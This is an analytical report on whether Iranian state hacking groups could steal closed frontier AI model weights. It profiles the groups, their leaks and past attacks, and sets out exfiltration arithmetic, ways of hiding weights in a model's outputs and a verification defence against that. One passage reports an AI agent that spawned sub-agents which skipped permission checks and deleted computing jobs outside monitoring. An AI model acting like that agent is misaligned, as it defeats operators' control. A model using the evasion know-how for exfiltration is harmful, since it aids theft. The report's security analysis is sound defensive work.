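# Iranian State Hacking and the Theft of AI Model Weights

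## What stealing a model's weights demands of an attacker

Iran's government hacks mainly through the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and the Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS). Their groups have a reputation for wiping victims' computers, tricking people out of passwords and publishing stolen files for political effect. Stealing the weights of a leading AI model would be different, because the thief would have to get into a company that expects spies, find one very large file, copy it out unnoticed, and then have the equipment to run the model.

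### What the weights are, and why a copy has value

Training an AI model produces its weights, a long list of numbers that determine how the model responds to a user's input. Most leading developers keep the weights of their models on servers they control, so customers can send questions and receive answers without getting access to the file. These models are called closed. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so nobody needs to steal them. The relevant targets are closed frontier models, meaning those at or near the best capability of their time.

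RAND (2024), a US public policy research organisation, explained that weights matter more than most other things a spy might take because a thief who has them can do without nearly all the money, chips, training data and know-how needed to rebuild the model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, but may be able to work it out from the weights. The copy runs outside the developer's monitoring, so the developer can't cut off the thief's access.

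Attackers may have a growing incentive to steal weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the 186-page disclosure of that name, relays the reasoning of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that theft looks easier by comparison as other ways to extract a model's abilities get harder. Anthropic has been closing off those other ways, such as distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers.

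RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the file seems to have come from someone who already had permission to hold it, so neither leak is much evidence of how well a developer's defences would withstand a break-in.

Each weight typically takes up a byte or two of storage, so a model with a trillion weights fills one or two terabytes (a terabyte, TB, is a thousand gigabytes, GB). In 2024, RAND put frontier models in the terabytes and expected substantial growth, and Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* describes "multi-terabyte" weights. Their size makes the weights harder to steal than the architecture, which an engineer could memorize. Compression can shrink a stolen file, usually with some loss of quality,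 so size is a weaker barrier than the raw figure suggests.

### Five requirements

An attacker who comes in over the network has to manage five things: entry, reach (getting from the first foothold to the weights), concealment, transfer (moving the file out) and use (running the model afterwards). A hacking group can be very good at one of these and have no record in another, so each needs its own evidence. Because an attacker needs all five, one with an even chance at each would succeed about one time in thirty if the chances were independent. They aren't quite independent, since a skilled team tends to be good at several.

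Getting into an AI company's systems looks like the easiest part of stealing a model's weights. In September 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme and meant no harm (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*), but they had far fewer resources than a state. A hacker also reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, according to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including one then called Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks.

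The useful evidence of an attacker's ability is a break-in at a company with similar precautions. Anthropic's staff log in with hardware keys that work only on the genuine site, so a password typed into a fake login page is not enough to get in, and their computers run only pre-approved software. Taking over thousands of neglected mailboxes does not show that a group can get past either control.

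The April contractors did not get access to the weights. Their key let them query a model, as paying customers do, through the vendor's environment rather than Anthropic's main service. To reach the weights, an attacker must get past further controls, which Anthropic lists in the February report. A second employee has to approve access, and only company-managed devices can log in to the systems that hold the weights. Administrators with special cloud privileges must reauthenticate every hour. The systems also refuse sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, which makes a stolen login much less useful to someone in another country. RAND adds that most work with a model does not require unrestricted access to the whole file, so a developer can put the weights behind narrow interfaces that let software use them but not copy them.

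The group would demonstrate reach by moving from an ordinary office computer to a separately guarded system, despite defences that required more than a password. The obvious way around those defences is to recruit an employee, who would already have entry and perhaps much of reach as well.

**Concealment.** Security firms call the time between an intruder's entry and discovery dwell time. How much skill a long dwell time shows depends on how closely the defenders were watching. Months inside a company that collects its logs centrally and scans them automatically for odd behaviour, as Anthropic does, would be much stronger evidence of skill than years inside a network where nobody reads the logs, which mainly takes patience.

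Even there, monitoring has gaps. The August commentary describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company's automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agent. The agent launched others that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. The case is only suggestive, because the gap was in the monitoring of AI agents and a human intruder might have set off other alarms. Still, staff discovered unauthorised activity on a sensitive system through the damage it did, and a thief copying a file would do no such damage.

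**Transfer.** The relevant measure is the largest amount of data a group has moved out of a network whose owner was limiting and watching the traffic, and how fast it did so. The total taken from many small victims is a poor substitute. The size of the weights becomes an obstacle at this stage, and it can be compared directly with the amounts of data Iranian operators are known to have stolen.

**Use.** The attacker must be able to run the stolen model, and developers can do little about this requirement because it comes after the theft. An organisation that already runs a very large open-weight model on its own chips, for many users at once, has shown that it has most of what it needs. Iran's ability to do this depends largely on its access to chips.

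### How long the copying takes

Transfer and concealment pull against each other, and simple arithmetic shows how:

days needed = file size ÷ hidden outflow per day

chance of staying unseen = (1 − p)^days

A thief who can hide 10 GB a day in normal traffic needs 200 days to copy a 2 TB file. If the defenders have a 1% chance of noticing the intruder on any given day, the thief has about a 13% chance of lasting that long. At 100 GB a day, the copying takes 20 days and the chance rises to about 82%.

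By those numbers, the thief does better to move quickly, but this assumes that moving ten times as much data a day is no more conspicuous, which is doubtful. The last column below assumes that p grows in proportion to the outflow, by one percentage point for every 10 GB a day.

| Hidden outflow per day | Days to move 2 TB | Chance unseen, p fixed at 1% | Chance unseen, p rising with outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
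| 5 GB | 400 | 2% | 13% |
| 10 GB | 200 | 13% | 13% |
| 50 GB | 40 | 67% | 13% |
| 100 GB | 20 | 82% | 12% |

Copying the weights faster barely helps the thief if the chance of detection rises with the amount of data leaving. The fixed column suits a defender who detects intruders by signs of their presence, such as an odd login or a strange program, and the rising column suits one whose alarms respond to the amount of data leaving. Real companies do some of each. No developer publishes its own p, and 1% is an illustration, so the table is better for showing the direction of these effects than for forecasting a real theft.

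An attacker also has to stay hidden while looking for the file. If finding it takes 90 days and moving it takes another 20, the attacker has to go undetected for 110 days. At a fixed 1% daily risk of detection, the chance of that is about 33%, compared with 82% if only the 20-day transfer had to stay hidden. An attacker who is slow to reach the file therefore needs to be better at hiding.

An egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a network in a given time, rules out the fastest transfers in the table. Anthropic introduced egress controls in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 security standard, and said in the February 2026 report that they were meant to make a large theft slower and easier to detect. Neither document gives the size of the cap, which is sensible, but it means outsiders can't fill in the table.

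### Hiding the file in a model's answers

A developer cannot cut the outgoing connection, because it has to send answers to customers. Data centres that run models often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). A thief who controls one of the servers could hide pieces of the weights in this traffic by altering the model's answers slightly, so that they still read normally. This technique is known as steganography. Simple filters that search for strange-looking text catch only crude attempts.

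Their defence, published in November 2025, relies on how a model picks its words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software chooses one using a random number. If the defender knows the random seed, the starting value from which the software derives those numbers, a separate, trusted machine can repeat the calculation and check whether the model would have chosen that token. In practice, small rounding differences between runs sometimes change the choice. A careful thief can hide data only within that variation, the size of which Rinberg and colleagues measured.

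They tested four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information a thief could get out to under 0.5%, which slows the theft by a factor of more than 200. They give the false alarm rate as below 1 in 100 in one place and 1 in 10,000 in another. This hundredfold difference in how many innocent answers the developer's staff would have to investigate affects whether anyone would leave the system on.

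The paper's worked example also needs a correction. For a 1 TB model and "1000Gb of traffic per day", the theft time rises from about one day without the check to more than 200 days with it. But Gb means gigabits, and a terabyte is 8,000 gigabits, so the theft would take 8 days without the check and about 1,600 with it. The published result holds only if the paper meant 1,000 gigabytes. Both calculations start from the worst case, in which the thief can fill the entire outgoing stream with stolen data.

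On the gigabyte reading, 0.5% of 1,000 GB is 5 GB a day, so stealing the 2 TB file would take 400 days, as in the table's top row. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a model leaked over many months may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it, which seems right given that new frontier models arrive every few months.

The protection covers only one channel. It does not stop a thief from copying the file from a backup or carrying out a storage drive, and the tested models are much smaller than the ones worth stealing. One of the five researchers works at Anthropic, which reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that runs on live traffic and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. In the process, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which has so far revealed one rare, harmless glitch. It has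 not published a figure for how much a thief could still smuggle past the prototype.

### RAND's scale and where the leading developers stand

Most discussion of these defences uses a scale from RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and senior staff of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack routes in nine categories. They included a route if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The experts then estimated how feasible the routes would be for five grades of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. The scores are rounded averages of informed opinion, not measured success rates, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes.

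Five security levels go with the five grades of attacker. Rinberg and colleagues summarise them roughly as follows.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions |

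On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify the story. Brianna Rosen, formerly of the US National Security Council, has closely examined both companies' security. She told the newspaper that neither is "even fully at Rand SL-3", which she called well below what a company needs against a state as capable as China.

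Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the method, but Anthropic concedes the main point in its own documents. Its ASL-3 standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3, does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders. The exclusion of insiders may help explain the rating just below 3, since RAND's level 3 is meant to cover them. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws. The public evidence on OpenAI is thinner and consists of the newspaper's sources, Rosen, and the earlier judgement in *Closing the AI Security Gap* that frontier companies in general are at roughly level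 3.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to improve their security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI recruits from the CIA. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's proposed remedies, which include cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and reducing staff access to sensitive material. All of these would slow research down. Anthropic's roadmap supports her view that such changes are difficult. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had run trial workloads in prototype environments and planned to isolate some systems that answer users soon, though it had not focused on matching physical security. Its target for a broad hardening of its systems is July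 2027.

Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect, because new data centres of uneven quality keep coming online and better AI models help intruders faster than defenders can adapt.

A rating of 3 does not mean that every government could steal the weights. Level 4 is the protection a developer needs against *leading* cyber-capable institutions, and Rosen's benchmark was China. Iran is also a state attacker, but judging whether its hackers are that capable requires looking at who they are and what they have achieved.

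## Who carries out Iran's state hacking

*Beyond Hacktivism*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), places the IRGC, a military force, under the supreme leader's direct control and the MOIS, a civilian intelligence service, under the presidency. Their tasks overlap a good deal, as both spy on foreign governments, hunt dissidents abroad and have carried out sabotage.

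The IRGC also has several separate bodies that employ hackers. *Leaks and Revelations* (2024), by the US threat intelligence firm Recorded Future, names four that give most of the work to outside companies: the IRGC's electronic warfare and cyber defence organisation, its intelligence organisation, a counterintelligence body, and the Quds Force, which runs operations abroad. US and Israeli strikes in February 2026 hit senior figures in both the IRGC and the MOIS, so any account of who commands what may be out of date.

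People often describe IRGC hackers as destructive and MOIS hackers as patient spies, and some cases fit. An IRGC team calling itself CyberAv3ngers broke into US water systems in 2023 and left anti-Israel messages, while the MOIS group APT34 has spied on Middle Eastern governments since at least 2014.

Other cases don't fit at all. In March 2026 the Justice Department attributed Handala, a supposed activist group, to the MOIS. Handala had just claimed a destructive attack on a US medical technology company. KELA, a threat intelligence firm, links APT34 itself to wipers, which are programs that destroy data. On the IRGC side, the group called APT42 spends a long time befriending officials before it tries to get into their accounts. *APT35 Internal Leak of Hacking Campaigns* (2025), by DomainTools, a firm that studies internet infrastructure, reverses the usual contrast. It describes MOIS groups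 as leaning towards first access and disruption, and an IRGC unit as the one that keeps long-term access to mailboxes. A quiet attempt to steal a model's weights could therefore come from either sponsor.

### The main groups

Security firms give the hacking groups they track their own labels, often "APT" (advanced persistent threat) and a number. Two of the names below are personas, invented activist groups that hide a state's involvement. Most of the targets and purposes come from *The Iranian Cyber Capability 2026* (Fokker and Fernández Provecho, 2026), a set of profiles by two researchers at the security firm Trellix. It does not cover APT33, which other firms have long described as spying on aviation and energy companies.

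| Group | Sponsor | Other names | Usual targets | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT33 | IRGC | Elfin, Peach Sandstorm | Aviation, defence and energy companies | Espionage |
| APT34 | MOIS | OilRig, Helix Kitten, Hazel Sandstorm | Governments, telecoms and energy firms in the Middle East | Espionage; some links to wipers |
| APT35 | IRGC | Charming Kitten, Phosphorus, Mint Sandstorm | Foreign ministries, telecoms, academics, journalists | Reading mailboxes over long periods |
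| APT42 | IRGC | Some firms merge it with APT35 | Senior government and defence officials | Getting into individuals' accounts and devices |
| MuddyWater | MOIS | Mango Sandstorm, Seedworm, Static Kitten | Governments, telecoms, banks and infrastructure | Espionage |
| Pioneer Kitten | Iranian state; IRGC link alleged | Fox Kitten, Parisite, Lemon Sandstorm | Middle Eastern energy and infrastructure; Israeli and US organisations | Long-term access; ransomware |
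| CyberAv3ngers (persona) | IRGC | None in wide use | Water and fuel systems, often with Israeli-made equipment | Disruption and political messages |
| Handala (persona) | MOIS | Void Manticore, the group behind it | Israeli and US organisations, dissidents, journalists | Destruction, leaks and threats |

Shamoon is wiper malware, though some articles list it as an Iranian hacking group. KELA connects a later version of it to APT34, but several teams can use the same malware, so finding Shamoon on a network does not identify the attacker.

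MuddyWater and APT34 are separate groups, though some security vendors' pages treat them as one. Both work for the MOIS and they share many targets, but CSIS and the Trellix researchers list them separately. TRT World's *US sanctions target Iran intelligence ministry over Albania cyberattack* reports that the US singled out MuddyWater when it sanctioned the ministry over a 2022 attack on Albania. Merging the groups would overstate the chance of meeting all five requirements, because it would credit one team with the abilities of two.

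APT35 and APT42 are harder to tell apart. DomainTools treats them as different firms' names for the same cluster of IRGC activity, while Trellix profiles them separately. Each firm sees only the intrusions its own customers suffer, so firms can reasonably group the same people differently.

### Contractors and private profit

Iran does much of its hacking through private companies. Recorded Future traces the practice to attacks on US banks in 2013, which investigators linked to two Iranian firms, ITSec Team and Mersad. DomainTools' *Iran's Intelligence Group 13* describes the IRGC's cyber command as a compartmentalized organization that uses contractors, proxy units and front companies so that it can deny involvement.

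The companies often share board members, and some dissolve and reappear under another name after the US exposes them. Emen Net Pasargad, which US prosecutors tied to interference in the 2020 presidential election, went into liquidation in August 2023. Its hackers kept working, and Fokker and Fernández Provecho describe them breaking into a French display company during the 2024 Olympics.

Some of these firms also sell surveillance and hacking technology in Iraq, Syria and Lebanon, reportedly with the Quds Force helping them gain access to those markets. Pioneer Kitten has moved into ransomware, locking victims' files and demanding payment. Trellix researchers estimate that it took in over $4 million from more than fifty attacks in four months, with a share for partners who supported Iran's aims.

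*Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*, a Treasury Department notice of 24 August 2026, is the most detailed official account of a group that mixes state work and private gain. It announced sanctions on five members of the group, which often hacks for the MOIS. According to Treasury, Mojtaba Ghal'eh-Kuhi and Behzad Mesri have led the group since at least summer 2023. Mesri was not among the five because the US had already sanctioned him in 2018 over the attempted extortion of an American media company.

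Three of the five, Keyvan Fayyaz Ghareh Blagh, Saber Shahbazi Balujeh and Mohammad Reza Kadkhoda'i, carry out most of the break-ins. Treasury says they have stolen data from US energy companies, defence contractors, healthcare institutions, IT companies and financial firms since late 2023, and hacked local, state and federal government offices in summer 2024. The fifth, Arman Kahzadian, concentrated on cryptocurrency and took over a wallet holding more than $30,000 in Bitcoin. Defense One's *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical-infrastructure breaches* (2026) reports that four of the five also face charges in the Justice Department's expanded case over the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company accused of stealing university research.

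Treasury also says that greed led some members to put their own profits ahead of the ministry's operations. It says Ghal'eh-Kuhi and Shahbazi Balujeh stole data from an Iranian telecommunications company in spring 2025. Treasury published these accusations in a campaign meant to isolate Iran, so it had an interest in making the hackers look corrupt. But the claims are specific, and it would be odd to invent a story about an Iranian spy service's contractors hacking a company in their own country.

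The defence contractors and IT companies are the most relevant victims for model theft because they are the most like an AI developer. Treasury did not name them, say how well they had protected their data or give the amounts stolen. The notice is therefore good evidence that the group can break in and steal data, but weak evidence that it could reach a separately guarded file or move terabytes unnoticed.

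Hackers who also steal for themselves make it harder to keep an operation secret for months. Stealing cryptocurrency on the side, perhaps with the same tools and rented servers, gives investigators more chances to find the main operation. A hacker who got into an AI company might also be tempted to sell the access to criminals, who would attract attention by using it.

A front company hides its state sponsor for a while, but it also has a registration, directors, a payroll and former staff who may hold grudges. Iranian dissident groups have used such traces to publish the names of firms, their managers and the officers who direct them.

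The effect of using contractors on skill is less clear. They let the state use talented people who wouldn't join a military force, but Recorded Future judges that US indictments probably make it harder for these firms to recruit skilled staff openly. Levi Gundert, then a Recorded Future executive, told The Cipher Brief some years ago that the Iranian government divides its tasks among the contractors. This limits what any one firm can reveal, but it would make a long operation harder if one contractor had to hand over to another halfway through.

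### How investigators identify a group, and how sure they are

Investigators rarely have one decisive clue, so they compare malware code, servers, language, working hours and choice of victims, and look for several that agree. Fokker and Fernández Provecho give the example of another Iranian group, Infy, which went quiet from 8 to 27 January 2026, exactly when Iran's internet was shut down. This timing strongly suggests that the group works inside Iran, though it cannot show who pays them.

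CSIS still counted the Handala persona among the groups that nobody had officially tied to the Iranian government, although SecurityWeek notes that many researchers already regarded it as a cover for Void Manticore, an MOIS group. The Justice Department then seized four websites that it had linked to one another through shared leak sites, Iranian internet addresses and a common "playbook" of destructive attacks and leaks under activist names. The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence* describes a 40-page warrant covering several such names since 2022. A DomainTools analysis also concludes that Handala and two earlier personas, Homeland Justice and Karma, are parts of one system serving the ministry.

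Shared servers and Iranian addresses are good evidence that an operation is Iranian. Attributing it to the MOIS rather than the IRGC requires more evidence, and confidence in that attribution rests partly on information the US government has not published. Agreement among private researchers adds support, but they often read one another's work, so their conclusions may not be independent.

Attribution to specific offices and people is even less certain. Recorded Future warns that the dissidents who publish names often contradict each other, and that people inside Iran may feed them false information. It could not confirm a dissident group's claim that Pioneer Kitten works for the IRGC's counterintelligence body. In mid-2025, hackers posing as think-tank staff approached US experts on Iran using methods that Trellix recognised from both IRGC and MOIS groups. Shared staff or copying could explain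 the overlap.

New personas make it harder to tell who is responsible. According to DomainTools, one called MrHex has posted material that may have come from Handala. The posts came after a forum user said in September 2026 that Handala had supplied information on Israeli and US targets.

Investigators can only attribute operations that someone has noticed, so the public record overrepresents careless hackers and badly hidden break-ins. This biases every judgement about Iran's ability. Files stolen from the hackers themselves are valuable partly because they include operations the victims may have missed.

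### What the leaked files show

In March 2019 someone using the name Lab Dookhtegan began publishing APT34's tools and stolen data. The leaker claimed to have worked on one of the group's campaigns and seemed to have a grudge against the ministry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian Espionage Group's Hacking Tools Posted on Telegram*.

Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, examined the files and found nearly 13,000 stolen logins, more than 100 hidden programs that let the hackers return to a web server, and signs of activity against 97 organisations in 27 countries. The logins came from only fifteen organisations, and most belonged to one whose entire staff directory had leaked. The most common targets were in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Jordan. Palo Alto Networks (2019) found China in fourth place, a reminder that Iran also spies on countries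 that might supply it with technology.

Unit 42 called APT34 "not particularly sophisticated" but extremely persistent, and willing to try new methods when old ones failed. The leaked files mostly confirmed what Unit 42 had already learned from victims' computers. This makes it less likely that the group had a hidden set of far better tools, at least in 2019.

The leak also contained names, phone numbers and photographs of people described as MOIS officers, Security Affairs reported. Unit 42 could not check those identities or confirm which Iranian body ran the group, though it saw no reason to doubt them. Check Point Research's *Iran's APT34 Returns with an Updated Arsenal* (2021) found APT34 using a new backdoor, apparently against a target in Lebanon, and said the group had been rebuilding its tools since the leak.

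The APT35 files that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2025 contain much more detail about staffing. DomainTools found monthly reports in which hackers logged their hours, tasks, phishing success and stolen passwords for a supervisor to sign. Separate teams wrote attack tools, collected passwords, ran the phishing and watched captured mailboxes. Entry logs matched the times of attacks, so at least some staff worked shifts in an office.

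DomainTools concludes that the unit's members were salaried state employees, not contractors. But Iran International's *Charming Kitten exposed*, based on leaked documents and an unnamed source, identified about 60 members who on paper worked for three companies offering services such as website design. Many of them had recruited relatives, and the commander ran two of the companies with his wife. The two accounts can both be true if the companies existed to hide state employees. Iran evidently uses both in-house teams with companies as cover and looser groups like the one Treasury described.

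Iran International and the security firm CloudSEK call the unit Department 40 of the IRGC's intelligence organisation, while DomainTools places it under Unit 50. All three name the same commander, Abbas Rahrovi. CloudSEK has high confidence that the leak is genuine because the files use the Iranian calendar, the Bitcoin payments really took place and the source code matches malware that researchers had analysed in 2023, though it accepts that parts remain unverified. Iran International is a broadcaster opposed to the Iranian government and also a target of that government. *Iran-linked hacker group doxes journalists and amplifies leaked information through AI chatbots*, from RRM Canada, the Canadian government's monitor of foreign interference, records a Handala-linked leak of personal data about the broadcaster's journalists in July 2025.

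APT35's targets included telecoms companies, customs agencies, energy firms and foreign ministries in Turkey, Lebanon, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, as well as people inside Iran. Iran International adds two Emirati police forces and the airlines FlyDubai and EgyptAir. Much of the stolen data fed a database for tracking individuals. None of the victims these researchers name is a leading AI developer. But when the hackers failed to get into Emirati police records, they turned to a contractor that worked with the police, and hackers could target an AI company's suppliers in the same way.

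The monthly reports hint at this sort of unit's strengths. Managers counted passwords and mailboxes and recorded how long access lasted, so staff had a reason to stay hidden. But someone who must show results every month has less reason to spend a year on one difficult company. From May 2022 the unit attacked mail servers through flaws that Microsoft had fixed the year before. This works against organisations that neglect their updates, but it would achieve little against a developer that installs them promptly.

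The APT35 unit's own security was poor. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* (2025) describes spreadsheets that list more than 80 passwords in plain text, alongside server rentals paid for in Bitcoin at about $56 each. The spreadsheets also list the website of Moses Staff, a persona used since 2021 to attack Israeli organisations and publish their files, so the team that secretly read diplomats' email also handled logistics for a group meant to attract attention. The unit left servers running and passwords working for weeks after the leak, whereas APT34 had replaced its tools after its own leak.

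## Destructive attacks and public leaks

Much of the public evidence about what Iran's hackers can do inside a large organisation comes from attacks they announced themselves, often on the same day and under an invented name. Few of the victims guarded anything as closely as a leading AI developer guards its weights.

### Saudi Aramco and Las Vegas Sands

At 11:08 a.m. on 15 August 2012, a program that researchers named Shamoon began overwriting the hard drives of Windows computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Aramco said the attack damaged about 30,000 workstations. Most of the staff were away for a Ramadan holiday, so the attackers probably chose the date to give the program time to spread.

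Chris Kubecka, who advised Aramco on security after the attack, traced it to a phishing email that an IT employee had opened around the middle of that year. If so, the hackers had been inside the network for a couple of months at most. Shamoon had three parts, which copied the program across the company's network, erased files and then overwrote the part of the disk needed to start the computer, and reported back on what had been erased. The attack was obvious without an investigation, because the wiped files contained part of a picture of a burning American flag and a group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed the attack online. Two weeks later, the attackers posted what they said was the chief executive's new password to prove that they still had access.

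Aramco's oil production continued because the systems that control it ran on an isolated network. CSIS's later analysis, *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, overstates what happened by counting Aramco among the cases in which Iran destroyed critical infrastructure. According to Kubecka, Aramco had spent most of its security budget on the control network and left the office network exposed. The hackers overran the office network, but there is no sign that they got into the control network, which was protected, as a model's weights would be.

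US officials blamed Iran for Shamoon. A similar wiper had hit Iran's own computers that April. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security firm, at first thought amateurs had made Shamoon by copying the earlier wiper, but it later dropped that view. New versions appeared in November 2016, January 2017 and December 2018. The Italian oil services company Saipem said the December 2018 version had crippled hundreds of its computers.

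The attack on Las Vegas Sands, an American casino company, moved even faster. In October 2013 its chief executive, Sheldon Adelson, suggested that the United States set off a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert as a warning. In December 2014 Bloomberg Businessweek reconstructed the attack that followed. Hackers spent January 2014 trying passwords against the company's casino in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, and on 1 February they got in through a server that staff used for testing web pages. There they found the login of a senior engineer who had visited from Las Vegas, which gave them access to the main network. On 10 February they released a wiper of about 150 lines of code that erased thousands of computers and servers. They also put employees' social security numbers on the company's websites, beside a photograph of Adelson with Israel's prime minister.

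Sands admitted at the time that someone had defaced its websites, but the press did not report the wider destruction for ten months. James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, publicly blamed Iran in February 2015. The attackers moved quickly, getting from a test server in Pennsylvania to control of the headquarters in nine days. But they relied on one engineer's password working in both places, which the hardware login keys that Anthropic's staff use are meant to prevent.

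### Albania

Iranian hackers first got into the Albanian government's network about 14 months before the destructive attack of July 2022, according to *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. They got in through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that had been public since 2019. Cybersecurity agencies ranked it among the most exploited flaws of 2020, according to The Record's *Iranian hackers spent 14 months in Albanian gov’t network before launching ransomware*.

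The hackers copied government email throughout 2021. By May 2022 they had started exploring the network and collecting passwords on a larger scale, and on 15 July they used ransomware and a wiper to take down government websites and public services. The persona Homeland Justice claimed the operation and published stolen documents.

Microsoft also investigated and concluded with high confidence, in a report reposted by Malware News, that different Iranian teams had handled entry, theft, destruction and publicity, and that the leaked files had been stolen months earlier. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft counted at least four teams. Several teams worked in sequence in Albania without losing access, although handing a long operation from one contractor to another looks like a weakness of Iran's system.

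Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran in September, and the hackers attacked again within days. *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*, an entry in a legal database run by the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE, describes an attack on the police system that records everyone entering and leaving the country. The hackers also published photographs and identity details of supposed criminal suspects. Some observers thought these came from a separate police intelligence database, but the police denied this.

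The hackers went unnoticed for fourteen months, the longest stay among the destructive cases here, probably partly because the organisation was not reading its logs closely. It had also left a well-known flaw open for two years. The second attack is further evidence of weak defences, since the hackers hit a national police system even though the government was by then on full alert.

### Stryker

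The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 11 March, shortly after midnight, Handala wiped computers throughout Stryker, a large American maker of medical devices. The HIPAA Journal's *Stryker Cyberattack Has Impacted First Quarter Earnings* (2026) reports that the hackers took over an administrator's account and used it to create another with the highest rights in the company's Microsoft systems. They then sent the wipe command through Intune, the Microsoft tool Stryker used to manage its staff's laptops and phones. Nobody has publicly established how they first got in.

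Handala's logo appeared on Stryker's login pages, and the group claimed responsibility on X. It said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems, while the HIPAA Journal puts the figure at almost 80,000 Windows devices. The attack disrupted Stryker's manufacturing, ordering and shipping, and some hospitals had to postpone operations that needed custom implants. Stryker was fully operational by early April. It reported a material effect on its first-quarter earnings but expected no material effect on the full year.

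Stryker said for several days that it had found no malware. It then revised this in its *Customer Updates* (2026), saying that it and Unit 42 had found a malicious file that ran commands and hid the hackers' activity. It is not publicly known how long the hackers had been inside its systems.

The claim most relevant to model theft is that Handala copied 50 TB of Stryker's data, equivalent to 25 copies of a 2 TB model. If the copying took six months, it would have averaged about 270 GB a day, nearly three times the fastest rate in the earlier worked example. The HIPAA Journal states the theft as fact, but *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026) reports that the company said its investigators had found no indication that any data was exfiltrated.

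Stryker made that statement within a week of the attack, and it had to correct what it had said about malware. At least six employee lawsuits allege that the hackers stole personal data, but these are only allegations. Handala seems to have claimed more than twice as many wiped devices as there were, and it had good reason to exaggerate the theft too. It may well have taken some data, but the 50 TB figure is too poorly supported to show that an Iranian group can move that much data.

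Stryker's products on Amazon's and Google's clouds kept working because their infrastructure was separate from the company's internal Microsoft systems. In both this attack and the one on Aramco, the hackers gained very wide control of one environment, and the systems outside it were unharmed. This doesn't prove that the hackers couldn't have reached those systems, since they may not have tried.

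The Stryker method is still more worrying for an AI developer than Shamoon. Anthropic lets only company-managed devices log in to the systems holding its weights, and the Stryker hackers took control of the tool that manages devices. An intruder with that much control over a developer's office systems might be able to weaken this restriction. The intruder would still need a second employee's approval, unless they also controlled that employee's account.

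### Stealing files in order to publish them

A hack-and-leak operation needs less access than a wiper attack, sometimes only a single mailbox. In August 2024 Microsoft reported that Iranian hackers had taken over the email account of a former senior adviser to a US presidential campaign and used it to send a phishing message to a high-ranking campaign official. Donald Trump's campaign then said it was the target. Since late July, someone using the name Robert had been sending Politico internal campaign documents, including a 271-page file on the background of JD Vance, Trump's running mate.

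The Justice Department charged three men in September 2024 and said they worked for the IRGC. According to the indictment, the hackers sent excerpts of stolen material to people linked to Joe Biden's campaign. The leading newspapers that received the documents chose not to publish them, but an independent journalist later published the Vance file. In mid-2025 the person calling himself Robert told Reuters that he held about 100 GB of email from people close to Trump and might release more. Nobody outside the group has confirmed the amount.

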